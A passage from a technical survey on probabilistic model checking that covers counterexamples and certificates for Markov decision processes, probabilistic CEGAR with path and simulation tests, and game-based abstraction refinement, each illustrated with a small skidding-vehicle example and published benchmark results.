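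For larger models, Funke and colleagues use a heuristic that needs only ordinary linear programs. The first program finds a certificate whose entries have a small sum. The second weights each entry by 1 divided by its previous value, which penalizes small entries more heavily, so they tend to drop to zero. Further rounds brought little improvement. The heuristic took less than five minutes on the two MDP benchmarks, and on the Markov chains its running time did not depend on the threshold. The older tool COMICS, which adds paths until the subsystem is critical, became slower as the threshold rose. The exact integer programs exceeded their 30-minute limit on almost all of the Markov chain instances.

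SWITSS gives the heuristic better initial objective weights. Five rounds took up to 192 seconds on a Crowds model with 27,849 states and up to 513 seconds on a network protocol with 66,720 states. Exact minimisation timed out on all the models in this comparison, so it is unknown how close these subsystems are to the smallest ones. Jantsch and colleagues judge from smaller instances that the heuristic does well. However, it sometimes returns a larger subsystem for a lower threshold than for a higher one, even though the smaller subsystem would be valid for both.

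Rounding weakens the proof. When Funke and colleagues checked their subsystems with the model checker PRISM, fewer than 0.5% of the instances deviated, and those by less than 10^-8. The SWITSS checker accepts certificates that satisfy the inequalities within a user-set tolerance. An error of nearly 10^-8 is harmless at a threshold of 5%, but it could exceed the aircraft limit of 10^-9. A certificate for such a rare event needs exact arithmetic or some slack in every inequality.

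*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to claims that combine several requirements, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. The requirements can also concern what happens infinitely often. Checking them involves finding the parts of the MDP where a run can stay forever, so Baier and colleagues certify that step too and combine it with Farkas certificates for reachability. They then use integer programs to compute smallest subsystems. They also report that the fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues, which can prove that a model is safe, come with a formally verified checker.

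### When a Markov chain is not enough

So far, every counterexample has consisted of a strategy and part of the Markov chain it produces. Chadha and Viswanathan show that this form is too narrow for PCTL, a logic in which probability claims can be nested or combined. They work with its safety fragment, which sets only upper limits on the probability of undesirable behaviour. For example, a claim in this fragment could be that the vehicle has at most a 5% chance of reaching a state from which it crashes with probability above 10%. They consider three candidates for a general form of counterexample and reject all three.

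Path sets fail because of the strict limits that no finite set can refute.

The second candidate is a tree-like MDP, in which every loop is a single cycle and the cycles are arranged in a tree. Chadha and Viswanathan give a chain of four states that reaches its target with probability 1, violating the claim "less than 1". Refuting this claim requires all of the probability, so a counterexample must reproduce every transition in full. But one state in the chain branches to two others inside a loop, which a single cycle cannot reproduce, so this chain has no tree-like counterexample. The running example has a similar loop, since s0 branches to u and v, and both lead back to s0. If the claims contain only limits of the form "at most p", a tree-like counterexample always exists, but it can be very large.

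The third candidate, a Markov chain, fails on an MDP with three states. The initial state offers two actions. The first leads to state 1 with probability ¾ and to state 2 with probability ¼, and the second reverses these probabilities. The claim is that at least one of two limits holds under all strategies: the next state is state 1 with probability below ¾, or it is state 2 with probability below ¾. The first action breaks the first limit and the second breaks the second, so the claim is false. No single Markov chain can break both limits, because its probabilities of moving to state 1 and state 2 would have to total at least 1.5. The counterexample therefore has to contain both actions.

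Chadha and Viswanathan therefore define a counterexample as a small MDP that violates the claim, together with a simulation relation. The relation matches each state of the small MDP with states of the full model that have the same labels and can simulate its behaviour. For each distribution available in a state of the small MDP, a matching state must have a distribution that gives at least as much probability to the corresponding states. This guarantees that the full model violates the claim too. The relation also records which abstract state each part of the counterexample came from, and a later validity test uses this information.

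Finding the smallest counterexample of this kind is NP-complete. The proof encodes the problem of covering a set of elements with as few of the given triples as possible. The initial state moves to each element with equal probability, from each element there is a choice of moving to any triple that contains it, and every triple leads to the target. To reach the target with probability 1, the counterexample must keep a triple for every element, so a smallest counterexample yields a smallest cover. The proof uses only a reachability claim, so the problem is hard even without the richer logic. Chadha and Viswanathan also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation for the full safety fragment.

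A minimal counterexample is much easier to find. No transition or state can be removed from it without losing the violation, though a smaller counterexample may exist elsewhere in the model. (Wimmer and colleagues use "minimal" to mean smallest.) The algorithm tries deleting each transition in turn, runs a model checker, and keeps the deletion if the claim still fails. It then removes the states that have become unreachable. It needs one check per transition, so it runs in polynomial time.

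The result depends on the order of the deletions. Suppose an initial state moves to state A with probability 0.5 and to each of five other states with probability 0.1, and all six lead to the same bad state. If the threshold for reaching the bad state is 0.45, the smallest counterexample has three states: the initial state, A and the bad state. But if the algorithm first tries deleting the transition to A, the paths through the other five states still have a total probability of 0.5, so the algorithm accepts the deletion. It then has to keep all five states, because four would give only 0.4. The resulting counterexample is minimal, but it has seven states, more than twice as many as the smallest.

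The threshold properties of learned models do not need the richer form. If a claim limits the probability of reaching a bad state, and a simple label on each state marks the bad ones, a single strategy that always picks the same action in the same state is enough to demonstrate a violation. The deletion algorithm then returns a Markov chain automatically. The same holds for claims with a step limit if the state includes a step counter. The richer form is necessary when a claim combines several thresholds that different strategies can break, as in the three-state example, or nests one probability claim inside another.

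## Testing a counterexample when the transition probabilities are known

With a threshold of 5%, the abstraction of the example chain breaches the limit with a single path of probability 6%, and the classical replay test wrongly accepts that path as real. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang (2008), in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, replace the replay with a test that measures how much of the abstract probability the concrete model can reproduce. (CEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.)

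The test works on programs made of guarded commands. The condition of a command is called its guard, and its updates have fixed probabilities. Every command and every update has a label of its own. The example chain becomes a program with three commands:

| Command | Guard | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| drive | the state is s0 | "severe" to u, 0.05; "mild" to v, 0.25; to goal, 0.70 |
| slide | the state is u | to s0, 0.50; to goal, 0.30; to bad, 0.20 |
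| drift | the state is v | to s0, 0.50; to goal, 0.46; to bad, 0.04 |

Two concrete states belong to the same abstract state if they satisfy the same predicates, which are true-or-false conditions on the program's variables. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers and other data has a solution, can build the abstraction directly from the commands. The tool therefore never has to list the concrete states, of which there may be infinitely many. Gaiser and Esparza point out in *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* that the method is limited to abstractions defined by predicates.

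The updates keep their labels in the abstraction. "Severe" and "mild" both lead from s0 to the abstract state E, but they remain separate transitions with probabilities 0.05 and 0.25 instead of merging into one with probability 0.30. Chadha and Viswanathan note that this can make the abstraction larger. In return, each abstract path specifies exactly which updates a concrete run must take.

### From an abstract strategy to a concrete one

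Hermanns and colleagues define a counterexample as an initial abstract state together with a strategy that reaches a bad state with probability above p. In each concrete state, the matching concrete strategy picks the same command as the abstract strategy does in the abstract state that contains it. If that command's guard is false in the concrete state, the run stops. The counterexample is realizable if the concrete strategy reaches a bad state with probability above p from at least one concrete initial state, and spurious otherwise.

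In the example, the abstract strategy picks "slide" in E and reaches bad with probability 7.06%. In the concrete chain, "slide" is available in u but not in v, so the run stops after every mild skid. The equation becomes x(s0) = 0.05 × (0.20 + 0.50·x(s0)), so the probability of reaching bad is 1.03%. This is below the 5% threshold, so the counterexample is spurious.

That figure is lower than the chain's true crash probability of 2.35%, because the concrete strategy omits all crashes after a mild skid. A spurious counterexample therefore doesn't prove that the chain is safe. With a threshold of 2.2%, this counterexample would still be spurious, even though the chain's crash probability exceeds the threshold. The loop would have to refine the abstraction and find the violation in a later round.

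### Measuring the realizable probability

The abstraction is meant to avoid solving the concrete equations, although they are easy to solve for five states. Hermanns and colleagues therefore split the counterexample into paths, use Han and Katoen's search to list them from most to least probable, and test each path separately.

A path with k steps is feasible if some concrete run follows it. To find out, the method writes down everything that such a run would have to satisfy. Let X₀, …, X_k stand for the values of the program's variables after each step. The trace formula is

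$$I(X_0)\wedge\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k}A_i(X_i)\wedge\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\big(g_i(X_i)\wedge X_{i+1}=f_i(X_i)\big)\wedge \mathrm{bad}(X_k)$$

Here I describes the initial states, A_i the i-th abstract state on the path, g_i the guard of the command taken there, and f_i the chosen update. The formula contains no probabilities, so an ordinary SMT solver can handle it. Any solution is a concrete run, and if there is none, the path is infeasible.

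With its labels, the 6% path from s0 through E to bad is really two paths.

| Update taken in s0 | Abstract probability | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% | no, because the run is in v, where the guard of "slide" is false |
| severe | 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% | yes, through u |

Unlike the classical replay, the labelled replay requires the run to use "slide" in E. Five sixths of the path's probability comes from runs that do not.

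If a program has several initial states, the test must also check which paths are feasible from the same initial state, because only their probabilities can be added. Suppose a vehicle may start at any speed, and three abstract paths lead to a crash. The first has probability 3% and requires a starting speed below 40, the second has 2.5% and requires a speed above 50, and the third has 1.5% and requires a speed above 30. Their probabilities sum to 7%, but no starting speed allows all three. A start at 55 allows the second and third, which total 4%, and a start at 35 allows the first and third, which total 4.5%, the highest for any starting speed. These three paths therefore do not demonstrate a breach of a 5% threshold.

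For each path, Hermanns and colleagues compute the weakest precondition, a formula e_i that describes exactly the initial states from which a run can follow the path. They obtain it by working backwards from the bad state through the updates and guards. With w_i for the probability of path i, the realizable probability mass of the listed paths is

$$r=\max_{s}\ \sum_{i}w_i\,[\,e_i \text{ holds in } s\,]$$

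where s ranges over the concrete initial states and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Finding this maximum is a weighted MAX-SMT problem: given formulas with weights, find values for the variables that satisfy formulas of the greatest total weight. Existing solvers can do this. Dehnert and colleagues present the method for programs with one initial state, where r is simply the sum over the feasible paths.

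The list covers only some of the paths, so the test must also allow for the rest. Let t be the probability with which the abstract strategy reaches bad, and ℓ the total abstract probability of the listed paths, including the infeasible ones. The unlisted paths have probability t − ℓ. Hermanns and colleagues prove a lemma in two parts:

$$r>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{realizable},\qquad r+(t-\ell)\le p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{spurious}$$

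The second part counts every unlisted path as feasible from the best start. If the total still does not exceed p, listing more paths cannot show that the counterexample is real. When neither condition holds, the test is undecided and has to list more paths. This reduces t − ℓ towards zero, so the test eventually decides unless the highest concrete probability is exactly p.

In the example, t is 7.06%, ℓ is 6% and r is 1%. The unlisted remainder, t − ℓ, is 1.06%. Adding it to r gives 2.06%, which is below 5%, so the counterexample is spurious.

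The sum was already 2.06% after the 5% path alone, when nothing was realizable and 2.06% was still unlisted. Listing the feasible 1% path only moved that probability from one term to the other. With a single initial state, only infeasible paths lower the sum, so one very probable infeasible path can settle the question. In an example from Dehnert and colleagues, the abstract strategy reaches bad with probability 1 and the threshold is 60%. The first path has probability 50% and is infeasible, so at most 50% can remain. (The rule in their survey counts feasible paths twice. It never rejects a realizable counterexample, but it may need a longer list. For the running example it gives 3.06% instead of 2.06%.)

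The implementation tests the paths in order and collects the feasible ones. When their total abstract probability exceeds p, it solves the MAX-SMT problem to check whether a single start state can realize enough of that probability. If the number of infeasible paths reaches a limit set by the user, it stops listing paths and refines the abstraction, even if the lemma does not yet show that the counterexample is spurious. Refining early can waste time, but it cannot produce a wrong verdict because the finer abstraction is also sound.

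### Deriving new predicates

An infeasible path shows where the abstraction is too coarse. Its trace formula has no solution, so if we split the formula at some step, the first part contradicts the second. A Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second and mentions only variables the two parts share. It describes the state at the split, so it can serve as a new predicate.

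In the example, the first half of the infeasible path implies that the run is in v after the mild skid. The second half requires the guard of "slide", which holds only in u. "The skid is mild" is therefore an interpolant, and adding it as a predicate splits E into u and v. The new abstraction is identical to the original chain, and its crash probability of 2.35% is below the 5% threshold. If the threshold were 2.2%, the same split would reveal a real violation, because the four most probable paths would all be feasible and their probabilities would total 2.25%.

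Hermanns and colleagues illustrate the step with a program in which a counter i starts at 0 and N is greater than 2. The initial predicates record only whether i is 0, whether i is below N and whether an error flag is set. In this abstraction, the error has probability 1, and the threshold is 0.3. In the most probable path, which has probability 0.81, the counter reaches N after two increments. This is impossible because N is greater than 2. The remaining paths have a total probability of at most 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the counterexample is spurious. After one increment, the first half of the path's formula implies that i < N − 1, while the second half requires the next increment to reach N. The next round adds i < N − 1 as a predicate and proves the property.

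The standard technique from non-probabilistic verification works here because a labelled path has already fixed every choice and every random outcome. It also has the same limits as in the non-probabilistic case. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) points out that the new predicates may not rule out error paths of other lengths, which then require further rounds of refinement.

Sometimes every listed path is feasible but no single initial state allows enough of them, as with the three speeds above. The group of initial states is then too coarse. Hermanns and colleagues take the best initial state that the MAX-SMT solver found and look for an interpolant between the conditions that state satisfies and those it does not. They describe this as a heuristic and do not guarantee that it removes the counterexample.

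If every round splits at least one abstract state, the loop must end on a finite model, because an abstract state that contains only one concrete state cannot be split. On an infinite model, the loop may run forever.

### Results with PASS

Hermanns and colleagues implemented the loop in a tool called PASS and compared it with PRISM 3.1.1, which builds the full model. Both ran on a 2.6 GHz Pentium IV with 1.5 GB of memory and a two-hour time limit. The first four rows below are for a wireless LAN protocol, in which a station waits a random time after a collision and increases a back-off counter. The property is the maximum probability that either station's counter reaches 3 or 6. The last three rows are for a protocol that sends a file in pieces and retransmits lost ones.

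| Model | Concrete states | Abstract states | PRISM | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless LAN, counter limit 5, reaching 3 | 5.2 million | 34,000 | 93 s | 72 s |
| Wireless LAN, counter limit 6, reaching 3 | 12.6 million | 34,000 | 302 s | 88 s |
| Wireless LAN, counter limit 6, reaching 6 | 12.6 million | 771,000 | 2,024 s | 306 s |
| The same with longer sending times | not built | 771,000 | over 2 hours | 311 s |
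| Retransmission, 16 pieces | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.4 s | 9 s |
| Retransmission, 32 pieces | 5,000 | 5,000 | 12 s | 21 s |
| Retransmission, 64 pieces | 10,000 | 10,000 | 26 s | 91 s |

Raising the counter limit from 5 to 6 more than doubles the concrete model but leaves the abstraction unchanged. States with a counter above 3 can still reach the target after a reset, but they do not lie on the paths with maximal probability, so the refinement never separates them. An earlier partition-refinement method by D'Argenio and colleagues separates states because their behaviour differs, whether or not the difference affects the property. Chadha and Viswanathan expect it to split the partition more than necessary.

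Nearly all the detail in the retransmission protocol matters for this property, so the final abstraction is as large as the original model, and PASS goes through eight or nine rounds of work without saving any states. Abstraction does help with a different property of the same protocol. PASS verified that property in 3 to 5 seconds for all files of more than 16 pieces at once, an infinite family of models that PRISM cannot build. It also proved that in a sliding-window protocol with a window of four and unbounded sequence numbers, the probability that the sender ever gets more than three packages ahead of the receiver is at most 3%.

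The number of paths can grow even when the abstraction does not. For one property of an Ethernet protocol, raising the counter limit increased the number of paths that PASS examined from 28 to 44, while the abstraction stayed at about 500 states. PASS examined at most 604 paths in the experiments, far fewer than the millions that a list of paths can require when the threshold is close to the true probability.

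These figures favour PASS somewhat, because each comes from whichever of the tool's automatic modes did best on that model. The modes differ, for instance, in the predicates they start from. In general, the method gives only upper bounds on the maximum probability, but for all the finite models in the experiments these bounds agreed with PRISM's results. Later versions of PASS also use games, which give both upper and lower bounds.

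### Testing by simulation

Chadha and Viswanathan test the whole counterexample at once, so their test also handles loops and strict limits. Their counterexample is a small MDP with a simulation relation. It is valid if the concrete model can also simulate the MDP using only concrete states from the abstract states that the relation records.

They use an example without probabilities to show why this last condition is needed. The abstraction contains three traces to a bad state, each four states long. The concrete system has a path of the same length to the bad state, so it can simulate all three traces if one may match the states freely. But the classical test accepts only the one trace that corresponds to a concrete path through the right groups.

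The algorithm starts by matching each state of the counterexample with all the concrete states in its group. It then removes every concrete state that cannot keep up. A concrete state q stays matched with a state a of the counterexample if, for each distribution μ available in a, it has a distribution μ′ such that

$$\mu(b)\le\sum_{q'\in R(b)}\mu'(q')\quad\text{for every state } b \text{ of the counterexample}$$

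Here R(b) is the set of concrete states still matched with b. Each removal shrinks these sets and may cause further removals, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. The counterexample is invalid if some state has no matches left or if the concrete initial state has been removed. Otherwise it is valid.

For the running example and a threshold of 5%, a minimal counterexample needs only the transitions from s0 to E, with probability 0.30, and from E to bad, with probability 0.20. In the first round, the algorithm removes v as a match for E because v moves to bad with probability 0.04 instead of the required 0.20. This leaves only u. In the second round, the algorithm removes s0 because it moves to u with probability 0.05 instead of the required 0.30. The counterexample is invalid because s0 is the initial state.

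This test can accept a breach that the path test rejects. Suppose the threshold is 1.3% and the deletion algorithm has kept v's distribution in E. The counterexample moves from s0 to E with probability 0.30, returns with 0.50 and crashes with 0.04, so its total crash probability is 1.41%. Both u and v return with probability 0.50 and crash with at least 0.04, and s0 reaches them with a combined probability of exactly 0.30, so the counterexample is valid and the chain breaches the threshold. The path test of Hermanns and colleagues requires the same command in every concrete state. The run therefore stops in u if the strategy picks "drift", which gives a probability of only 1.14%, and in v if it picks "slide", which gives 1.03%. The path test would reject both strategies and would have to separate u from v before it could confirm the breach.

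Simulation also handles loops without unrolling them. In the example, the comparison treats the return from E to s0 as a single transition, however often a run takes it. The same algorithm works for claims that nest or combine several probability limits, because any violation of a property in the safety fragment of PCTL carries over through the simulation to the concrete model.

Chadha and Viswanathan contrast their test with one from earlier work on two-player games, which accepts a counterexample only if all the concrete states in each group can reproduce it. That requirement is stricter than necessary, so the earlier test rejects some real violations.

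When the test fails, the algorithm returns the state and the distribution at which it failed, and the refinement splits the groups involved. In the 5% example, the test fails at the transition from s0 to E, so the refinement splits E into the part still matched, u, and the rest, v. Interpolation led to the same split. In general, one distribution leads to several abstract states, and the refinement may have to split all of them as well as the state where the test failed, whereas the classical method usually splits just one state.

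One such step does not always eliminate the counterexample. In the example without probabilities, one spurious trace passes through a group of two states. The first state can continue to the bad state, but no transition from the previous group leads to it. The second has an incoming transition but cannot continue. Separating the two removes the version of the trace through the first state, but the version through the second remains in the refined abstraction, and removing it takes another refinement step. For probabilistic models, Chadha and Viswanathan prove that each step rules out at least one way of matching the counterexample with the refined abstract states. The new partition is always strictly finer, so the loop makes progress. They observe that Hermanns and colleagues state no comparable guarantee for their own refinement.

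The drawback is the running time, which is at most proportional to n²m², where n is the number of states and m the number of transitions in the concrete model. For the wireless LAN model with 12.6 million states and 28 million transitions, n²m² is about 10^29. For claims that use only limits of the form "at most p", Chadha and Viswanathan also describe an algorithm that unrolls the counterexample step by step during the check. It replaces one factor of n with the depth of the unrolling, which helps if a shallow unrolling is enough. They had not implemented either algorithm, and they expected large models to require versions that work on formulas, as PASS does, instead of on individual states.

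### One probability for each path

The path test uses w_i as the probability of path i, whichever concrete run follows the path. This is correct for the programs that Hermanns and colleagues consider, because the program text fixes the probability of every update. The guard determines whether a command is available, and the variables determine where an update leads, but "severe" has probability 0.05 in every state where "drive" is available. All concrete versions of a labelled path therefore have the same probability. The solver only has to determine which paths are feasible from a common start, and the weights come from the abstraction.

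The test can fail if the probabilities depend on the state. Suppose one command, "skid", replaces "slide" and "drift" and moves to bad with probability 0.20 in u and 0.04 in v. Its guard holds in both states, so the path through v is now feasible. The abstraction still uses the worst case for E, 0.20, which gives this path a weight of 5% and the two paths together a weight of 6%. The test would therefore report a realizable breach of the 5% threshold, although in the concrete chain each path has a probability of 1%, for a total of 2%.

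Dehnert and colleagues explain that state-dependent probabilities can also give a single abstract state infinitely many distributions, which makes the usual game-based abstractions infinite. Ferrer Fioriti, Hahn and colleagues developed a separate construction for such models in *Variable Probabilistic Abstraction Refinement* (2012). The simulation test compares each concrete state's distribution individually, so it does not rely on equal probabilities, but it requires a finite number of states and the exact distribution of each one.

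A learned model could satisfy the assumption if its noise took only a few fixed values with fixed probabilities. Each value would act as a labelled update, and the trace formula would contain the neural network as the function f_i. With Gaussian noise and a grid, the probability of moving from a state to a given cell depends on the mean the network predicts for that state. Two states in the same cell usually have different means, so the same abstract path has a different probability from each.

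## Game-based abstraction: separating two kinds of choice

In the abstractions tested so far, a single strategy resolves every choice. For an MDP, this combines a real choice, which action to take, with an artificial one, which concrete state the run is in. This gives one interval that must contain both the minimum and the maximum probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that if one strategy almost always avoids the target and another almost always reaches it, the interval is close to [0, 1] even for an excellent abstraction, so we cannot tell from its width whether refinement would help. They therefore give the two kinds of choice to two different players.

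### Building the game

In each round of the game, player 1 picks a concrete state from the current group, player 2 picks one of that state's actions, and chance then determines the next group. Kattenbelt (2010), in *Automated Quantitative Software Verification*, calls the players A and C, for "abstraction" and "concrete".

The game follows from a partition of the states. Let D(s) be the set of distributions available in a concrete state s. The game needs only their lifted versions μ̄, which give the probability of moving to each group, as in the background section:

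$$\overline{D}(s)=\{\bar\mu : \mu\in D(s)\}$$

In a group q, player 1 chooses among the sets D̄(s) of its members, and player 2 chooses one distribution from the chosen set. If two concrete states have identical sets, the game stores the set only once. For example, skids to the left and to the right would count as one option if they led to s0, goal and bad with the same probabilities. Without this merging, player 1 would need a separate option for every concrete state, and the game would be no smaller than the model. Even with merging, a group can have many different sets, and the game then takes a lot of computation to construct.

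To illustrate the players' roles, suppose the driver in the example can brake or steer during a skid. Every action returns the vehicle to s0 with probability 0.50, leads to a crash with the probability listed below, and otherwise leads to goal.

| State | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|
| u (severe skid) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| v (mild skid) | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The safest strategy steers in u and brakes in v, and it crashes with probability 0.016/0.85, or 1.88%. The most dangerous strategy brakes in u and steers in v, and it crashes with probability 0.035/0.85, or 4.12%. If E again groups u and v, player 1 decides in E whether the skid is severe or mild, and player 2 then decides whether to brake or steer.

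### Four bounds from one game

A strategy σ₁ for player 1 and a strategy σ₂ for player 2 together determine the probability of reaching bad. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that four combinations of the lowest value (inf) and the highest value (sup) bound the concrete probabilities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\inf_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\ &\le\ \Pr\nolimits_{\min}\ \le\ \sup_{\sigma_1}\inf_{\sigma_2}\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\\
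\sup_{\sigma_2}\inf_{\sigma_1}\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\ &\le\ \Pr\nolimits_{\max}\ \le\ \sup_{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}
\end{aligned}$$

Player 2 always has the same aim as the concrete strategy, minimising in the first line and maximising in the second. Player 1 minimises for the lower bounds and maximises for the upper bounds.

| Bound | Player 1 | Player 2 | Choice in E | Result from s0 |
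|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, minimum | minimises | minimises | v, brake: 0.04 | 1.41% |
| Upper, minimum | maximises | minimises | u, steer: 0.12 | 4.24% |
| Lower, maximum | minimises | maximises | v, steer: 0.10 | 3.53% |
| Upper, maximum | maximises | maximises | u, brake: 0.20 | 7.06% |

The two outer bounds hold because the players can together imitate any concrete strategy. Player 1 picks each member of the group with the probability that the concrete run is in that member, given the history, and player 2 takes the same action as the concrete strategy. The players can therefore reproduce the probability that any concrete strategy gives, so that probability lies between the lowest and highest values they can reach together.

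The inner bounds need a different argument. For the lower bound on the maximum, player 2's best strategy prescribes an action for every concrete state that player 1 might pick, so the concrete MDP can follow it too. The MDP's actual state at each step is then one of player 1's possible picks. The strategy guarantees at least 3.53% against all of player 1's possible picks, so it reaches at least that probability in the concrete MDP, where the actual value is 4.12%. The upper bound on the minimum works the same way with the aims reversed, because the order of sup and inf does not affect the value of these games.

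With a threshold of 3%, the game proves that the MDP is unsafe, since the MDP's maximum probability is at least 3.53%. The merged abstraction cannot prove this because it only places both probabilities between 1.41% and 7.06%. The proof also gives a concrete strategy that breaches the threshold by braking in severe skids and steering in mild ones. To explain the breach, one can fix this strategy and look for a path set or a critical subsystem in the resulting Markov chain.

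If the designer can still choose the controller that selects the actions, the upper bound on the minimum is the useful one. Here it guarantees that some strategy keeps the crash probability at or below 4.24%. *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024) uses a similar guarantee for a whole family of MDPs. In its game, one player picks a member of the family and may switch to another during the run. If the other player can still achieve the goal, one strategy works for every MDP in the family.

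Separating the two kinds of choice can tighten the bounds a lot, even in tiny models. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that groups seven states into four. The minimum probability of reaching the target is 0.15. The game bounds it by [0, 0.5], while merging both kinds of choice gives only [0, 1]. In the example of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the minimum is 15/19 and the maximum is 18/19. The game bounds the minimum by [0.7, 8/9] and the maximum by [8/9, 1], while the merged abstraction gives [0.7, 1] for both.

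In a Markov chain, player 2 never has a choice, so the game is no more precise than the merged abstraction. For the original chain, both give 1.41% and 7.06%.

### Finer partitions

Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that a finer partition never loosens any of the four bounds, provided that the target states form a group of their own in both partitions. Splitting a group restricts player 1, who can no longer pick a state from the other part, but player 2 can still use every action of the state that player 1 picks. Since player 1 pushes the lower bounds down and the upper bounds up, this restriction can only tighten the bounds or leave them unchanged. The formal proof shows how to reproduce the finer game's strategies in the coarser game.

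If every group contains a single state, player 1 has no choices to make and all the bounds are exact. The theorem that the bounds are correct therefore follows from the theorem about finer partitions.

Monotonicity also saves computing time. The lower bounds from one round are still valid after a split, so the next round can start its calculation from them instead of from zero. On the largest model of a randomised consensus protocol, this and related shortcuts saved Kattenbelt and colleagues about 41,900 seconds, and the remaining calculations took about 12,300 seconds.

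### Refinement without a counterexample

Game-based refinement compares bounds on the maximum with the threshold p, instead of listing paths to check whether a counterexample is spurious, as the path test in the previous section does. If the upper bound is at most p, the model is safe, and if the lower bound exceeds p, the breach is real. Otherwise, the method splits a group and solves the game again. It can also work without a threshold and continue until the bounds are within a chosen distance ε of each other.

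To decide where to split, the method compares player 1's choices for the lower bound with those for the upper bound. If the bounds differ, these choices must differ in at least one group. If the choices were the same in every group, fixing them would leave an MDP in which only player 2 chooses. Player 2 has the same aim in both calculations, and an MDP has only one maximum probability, so the two bounds would be equal.

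In the original chain, player 1 picks v in E for the lower bound and u for the upper bound. Splitting E into u and v removes the choice, and both bounds become 2.35%. This shows that the chain meets the 5% threshold. It also shows that the chain would fail a 2.2% threshold, without listing the four paths that the path test needed.

Kattenbelt and colleagues describe two ways of splitting. Strategy-based refinement takes one optimal strategy for each bound. Wherever player 1's choices differ between the two, it divides the group into the states behind the lower-bound choice, those behind the upper-bound choice, and the rest.

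A bound often has several optimal strategies, however, and picking one of them can separate states for no good reason. Value-based refinement considers all of them. For the minimum probability, it computes two subsets of each group q:

$$q_{\mathrm{lb}}=\{s\in q : \mathrm{lb}(s)=\mathrm{lb}(q)\},\qquad q_{\mathrm{ub}}=\{s\in q : \mathrm{ub}(s)=\mathrm{ub}(q)\}$$

Here lb(s) and ub(s) are the bounds that result if player 1 picks s. The method then splits q into up to four parts: states in both subsets, only the first, only the second, or neither. In an example with five states, only s2 attains the lower bound of its group, while s0 and s1 both attain the upper bound. Strategy-based refinement separates all three states because its strategy has to pick either s0 or s1, whereas value-based refinement keeps s0 and s1 together.

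Both methods split at least one group whenever the bounds differ, so on a finite model they reach any required precision. If the initial partition keeps bisimilar states, which behave identically, together, neither method separates them. The loop therefore also ends on an infinite model if merging its bisimilar states leaves finitely many states.

However, some splits aren't useful, because both methods try to tighten the bounds in all groups, even if the property concerns only the initial state. In the experiments, the bounds for the initial state sometimes stayed almost constant for several rounds and then jumped. *MeGARA* (2014) applies a related game to models with random delays. It considers only groups that one of the two strategy pairs can reach from the initial state and whose bounds differ by more than ε.

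### Small abstractions, slow construction

Kattenbelt and colleagues tested both methods on five protocols. Each run started with three groups of states (initial, target and all others) and stopped when the relative difference between the bounds for the initial states fell below 0.0001. The table shows the largest instance of each protocol, with results for strategy-based refinement before the slash and value-based refinement after it. The last column gives the time PRISM needed for the full model.

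| Model | Concrete states | Abstract states | Refinements | Time (s) | PRISM (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 8 hosts, 128 addresses | 2,092,513 | 1,720 / 855 | 217 / 128 | 4,293 / 3,300 | 270 |
| Wireless LAN, counter limit 5 | 1,295,218 | 5,569 / 3,605 | 406 / 406 | 4,512 / 4,625 | 90 |
| Ethernet, counter limit 7 | 2,221,189 | 3,297 / 3,176 | 266 / 267 | 3,687 / 3,580 | 134 |
| FireWire, delay 240 ns | 84,152 | 7,956 / 5,572 | 203 / 2,379 | 833 / 7,681 | 25 |
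| Consensus, 5 processes, K = 16 | 1,257,216 | 9,987 / 4,144 | 282 / 1,027 | 39,803 / 34,133 | 14,956 |

In the Zeroconf protocol, a device joining a network picks a random address and asks the other devices whether it is already in use. The property checked is the minimum probability that the device ends up with a valid address. Value-based refinement reduced the largest model by a factor of about 2,400. (Kattenbelt and colleagues describe reductions of up to four orders of magnitude, but this one, at slightly more than three, is the largest in their results.) Raising the number of addresses from 32 to 128 almost quadruples the size of the concrete model but leaves the abstraction at around 870 states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues had designed a partition for this protocol by hand that distinguishes only free from occupied addresses. With eight hosts and 64 addresses, it has 881 groups, compared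 with 877 for the automatic method.

Value-based refinement always produced the smaller abstraction, but it was not always faster. On FireWire, it took more than eleven times as many refinements and nine times as long.

A relative precision of 0.0001 can be too coarse for rare failures because it applies to the probability of success, which is close to 1 in Zeroconf. In the 2006 version of the model with eight hosts and 64 addresses, the exact minimum probability of success is 0.99998722, so the worst-case probability of failure is about 0.0013%. The stopping rule allows a gap between the bounds of up to 0.01 percentage points, almost eight times that probability. To check a threshold on the failure itself, the loop should measure precision relative to the failure probability or continue until the threshold lies outside the bounds.

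The numerical method approaches each bound from below and stops when successive values hardly change, so the result may be slightly too low. This is harmless for a lower bound, but an upper bound that is too low could make an unsafe model appear safe. A proof would therefore need a final check, such as the test for upper bounds in the background section.

PRISM was faster than the refinement loop on every model in the table. The prototype first used PRISM to build the complete MDP and then derived each game from it. In the Zeroconf run with 855 abstract states, constructing the games took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds, while solving them took about 7. Kattenbelt and colleagues wanted to show that games make good abstractions and did not expect to beat PRISM on models that it can build. Building the full model first is impossible for a learned model with continuous states, because it has infinitely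 many states.

The loop has since been built into Storm, an established model checker. The implementation described in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) derives the first partition from the property and refines it until the bounds are precise enough.

### Building the game from program code

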